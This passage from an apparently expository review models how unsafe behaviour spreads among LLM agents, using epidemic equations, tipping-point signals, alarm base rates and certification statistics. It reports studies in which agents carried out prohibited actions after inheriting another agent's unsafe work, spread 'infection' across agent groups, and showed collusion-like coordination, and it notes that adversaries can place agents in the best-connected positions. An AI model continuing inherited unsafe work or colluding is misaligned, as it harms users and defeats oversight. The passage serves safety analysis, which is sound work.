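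Okawa's proposed remedy, mixing agents with different temperatures, has weaker support. Groups with temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 showed less bias in the investment test, but they also had six agents instead of ten. Under Okawa's formula, that mixture changes the average response by less than one per cent compared with setting every agent to 1.5, so the formula doesn't explain the improvement, if it is real. Okawa also reports better investment returns, but measured them over only five weeks.

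### Unwanted behaviour as an epidemic

Epidemic models describe spread from one individual to another. The simplest well-known version divides a population into the shares who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). They change over time according to

dS/dt = −αSI

dI/dt = αSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The infection rate α depends on how often individuals meet and how likely each meeting is to pass on the infection. With a recovery rate γ, an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The reproduction number, R₀ = α/γ, is the average number of others that one infected individual infects when almost everyone is susceptible. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

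Early on, S is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate α − γ. Early case counts reveal that difference but not the two rates separately. The final size depends on their ratio. The share f who are ever infected satisfies

f = 1 − e^(−R₀f)

when the outbreak starts with very few cases. The table compares two outbreaks that begin in the same way.

| | α = 0.5, γ = 0.2 | α = 0.9, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
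| Early growth rate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reproduction number | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest share infected at once | 23% | 6% |
| Share ever infected | 89% | 58% |
| Share ever infected if contacts are halved from the start | 37% | close to 0 |

An operator who saw only the early growth would not know whether halving contacts would stop the outbreak. Tracking individual agents would help distinguish the two cases, because an infection lasts five time units on average in one and less than two in the other.

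The operator would also need to know whether recovered agents can be infected again. If recovery gives no protection, the infection settles at 60 per cent of the population with the first pair of rates and 33 per cent with the second.

### One measured step and many assumed ones

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a model of this kind to explain how a rare lapse by one agent could become a collective failure. When all agents are alike, their reproduction number is

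R₀ = (λ/γ) × q

where λ is now the rate at which an affected agent passes material to others, γ is the rate at which it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour.

They measured something close to q for a single step. In 20 test scenarios, agents running four language models carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when their context contained another agent's unfinished unsafe work. Every model carried out the action less often when asked for it directly than when it inherited the unfinished work, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Knowing that an agent refuses a harmful request is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to harmful work it inherits.

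Wu and colleagues also found that information could pass between supposedly separate test runs in some set-ups. But they didn't measure how often agents pass material on, how quickly they recover, or R₀ itself. If each affected agent reaches one other agent before it recovers, the measured rates give an R₀ between 0.40 and 0.95, and every outbreak dies out. If each reaches ten, R₀ is between 4 and 9.5.

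The rate of first lapses is just as uncertain. Wu and colleagues point out that seeing no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9 per cent. It is also compatible with one lapse in 10,000 decisions or one in a million. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one lapse would be 63 per cent at the first rate and 1 per cent at the second. The share of harmless runs can't be used to measure recovery either, because some agents did no harm only because they ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

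The real incidents that prompted the paper, in which agents gathered on shared message boards, do not settle the matter either, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might have found the boards independently or through common inputs rather than through contact with one another.

### An infection curve that nobody compared with the equation

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, recorded what Wu and colleagues did not, the spread of an infection through a whole group over many rounds. The program paired 128 agents at random in every round, and one agent in each pair could infect the other. If p is the infected share, their equation is

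next p = p + ½ap(1 − p) − cp

where a is the chance that exposure infects an agent and c is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infection can persist only if a is more than twice c.

Ma and colleagues assumed this equation and never compared it with their recorded curves, though the comparison is easy. If every exposure infects and nobody recovers, then starting from four infected agents, the equation gives 51 per cent infected at round 8 and 99 per cent at round 16. In their undefended groups running LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, the recorded figures were 47 to 55 per cent at round 8 and 97 to 100 per cent at round 16.

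Groups running Qwen2-VL levelled off at around 90 per cent. With *a* still at 1, that level implies a recovery chance of 5 per cent per round. The equation then gives 41 per cent at round 8 and 88 per cent at round 16, and the recorded figures were 41 and 89. The match is this close partly by luck, because the round 8 figure would vary by about seven points between runs by chance alone.

The infection in these groups grew about as fast as the pairing allowed. Because a probability can't exceed 1, growth that fast leaves little room for recovery, so these groups avoid the usual identifiability problem. The random pairing also guarantees that agents mix evenly, as the equation assumes. Agents that keep the same contacts might not follow the equation, and neither would agents that learn to resist.

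### The record with human epidemics

Forecasters of human epidemics have much more experience with such models. In 2024, Velma Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in the United States that 24 teams had made one to four weeks ahead. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed the latest weekly count would continue. Most forecasts beat it, but even the most accurate were unreliable when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of them.

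In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths and found that a combination of all the models was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead. A compact model of agents could likewise beat a forecast of no change on average and still fail at the start of a cascade, when a warning would be most useful.

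### An alarm that is usually wrong

When an event is rare, even an accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings. Suppose 1 per cent of deployments tip into a harmful state, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of them but also sounds in 10 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 deployments, 100 tip and the alarm catches 90. It also sounds in 990 of the 9,900 that don't tip, so only 90 of its 1,080 warnings, or one in twelve, are right.

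The alarm can still be useful. A deployment with no warning has about a 0.1 per cent chance of tipping, compared with 1 per cent before the check. Acting on a warning makes sense if it would prevent a loss more than twelve times as large as the loss it would cause, so a short pause might be justified where a permanent shutdown would not be. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half the warnings to be right.

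Ma and colleagues' method for detecting infected agents has the same problem. In one test it caught 96 per cent of infected agents and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of healthy ones, and 86 per cent of the agents it flagged were infected. Ma and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the agents in that test were infected, but these figures imply about 30 per cent. If one agent in a hundred were infected and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in eight flagged agents would be infected.

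Nobody knows the base rate for real deployments. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that conformity and collusion-like coordination arose frequently in its tests. If 30 per cent of deployments tipped, about four in five alarms in the example would be correct. But researchers build such tests to expose group failures, so the rates they find may be much higher than in ordinary use.

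### Signals before a tipping point

Some early-warning signals don't require a fitted model. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The systems' fluctuations also grow larger, and each state resembles the previous one more closely. Ecologists and climate scientists look for these changes as warnings.

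The conformity model shows why slower recovery from disturbances might warn that a group of agents is close to tipping. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 1.1 rounds. This takes 2.6 rounds if 25 stubborn agents oppose every 100 ordinary ones, just short of the 28 needed to tip the group. But if all the stubborn agents arrive at once, the group tips without recovery gradually slowing first.

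In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified a selection bias in how researchers test such signals. Researchers often examine historical records because they know the system collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs often showed apparent warning signals, because a long series of unlucky shocks can look like slower recovery.

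A fair test therefore has to include groups that didn't tip and count how often the signal appears in them. The chat logs that Johnson and Huo used to test their fusion-fission warning can't be used this way for whole conversations. Researchers working with language-model agents can choose the groups in advance and run all of them to the end.

### Adversaries, updates and warnings that change the outcome

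Past failure rates are a poor guide when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an adversary can choose the conditions in which the group is weakest. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, overturning a convention took far fewer agents when they occupied the best-connected positions. A limit based on randomly placed stubborn agents could therefore be several times too high. Publishing the limit might also help an adversary decide how much effort to make.

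A measured parameter can become outdated when the provider updates the language model. Suppose h is 0.1 and an update raises β from 1.3 to 1.5. The group now has an unfavourable stable state that it did not have before, although individual agents hardly change. When three-quarters of the group oppose the favoured opinion, an agent chooses it 26 per cent of the time before the update and 23 per cent afterwards. With 400 replies from each version, that difference is about one standard error, so a small routine check would probably miss it.

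Changes of this size are plausible. In each of the three model families that De Marzo and colleagues compared, the larger model had a higher β for most opinion pairs. Okawa found that instruction-tuned models often differed from their base models. An operator could keep the language model version fixed, or repeat the measurements after every update and suspend the old limit until the new results are available.

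A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further action or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, including unreported cases. Governments and aid organisations greatly expanded their response, and the whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The difference doesn't show how wrong the estimate was, because the estimate assumed no further action or changes in behaviour. Researchers can solve this problem for AI agents by copying a group in an isolated test environment, acting on the warning in some copies and leaving the rest alone.

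### Ranking designs, setting limits and certifying safety

The evidence a compact model needs depends on the decision it will support. A model used to choose the safer of two designs only has to rank them correctly, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. The test is to rank designs that the modeller didn't use for fitting and compare the result with that of a simple rule, such as ranking by the bias of a single agent. Okawa's mixed groups come close to such a test. A compact model can still get the order wrong, as Yang's coupling gain would have for groups running different language models.

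Setting a limit, such as the number of unverified agents a group may admit, requires an accurate estimate of the tipping point. If a model predicts that 15 stubborn agents will tip a group and the true number is ten, a limit of 12 is unsafe even though it is below the prediction. The modeller needs to know how far the model can overestimate the tipping point on new questions, prompts and group sizes. De Marzo and colleagues show that their average predictions track the observed tipping points closely. An operator would also need to know the largest errors when stubborn agents argue persuasively and occupy the most influential positions.

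Certifying safety means showing that failure is sufficiently unlikely under every permitted condition. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs with no failures, or about 30,000 for fewer than one in 10,000. Those runs have to represent actual use, and the tester has to repeat them when the language model changes. Adversaries require separate tests, because random runs may never include the conditions an adversary would choose. Running the compact model 30,000 times takes little compute, but it estimates how often that model fails, and the agents may fail at a very different rate.
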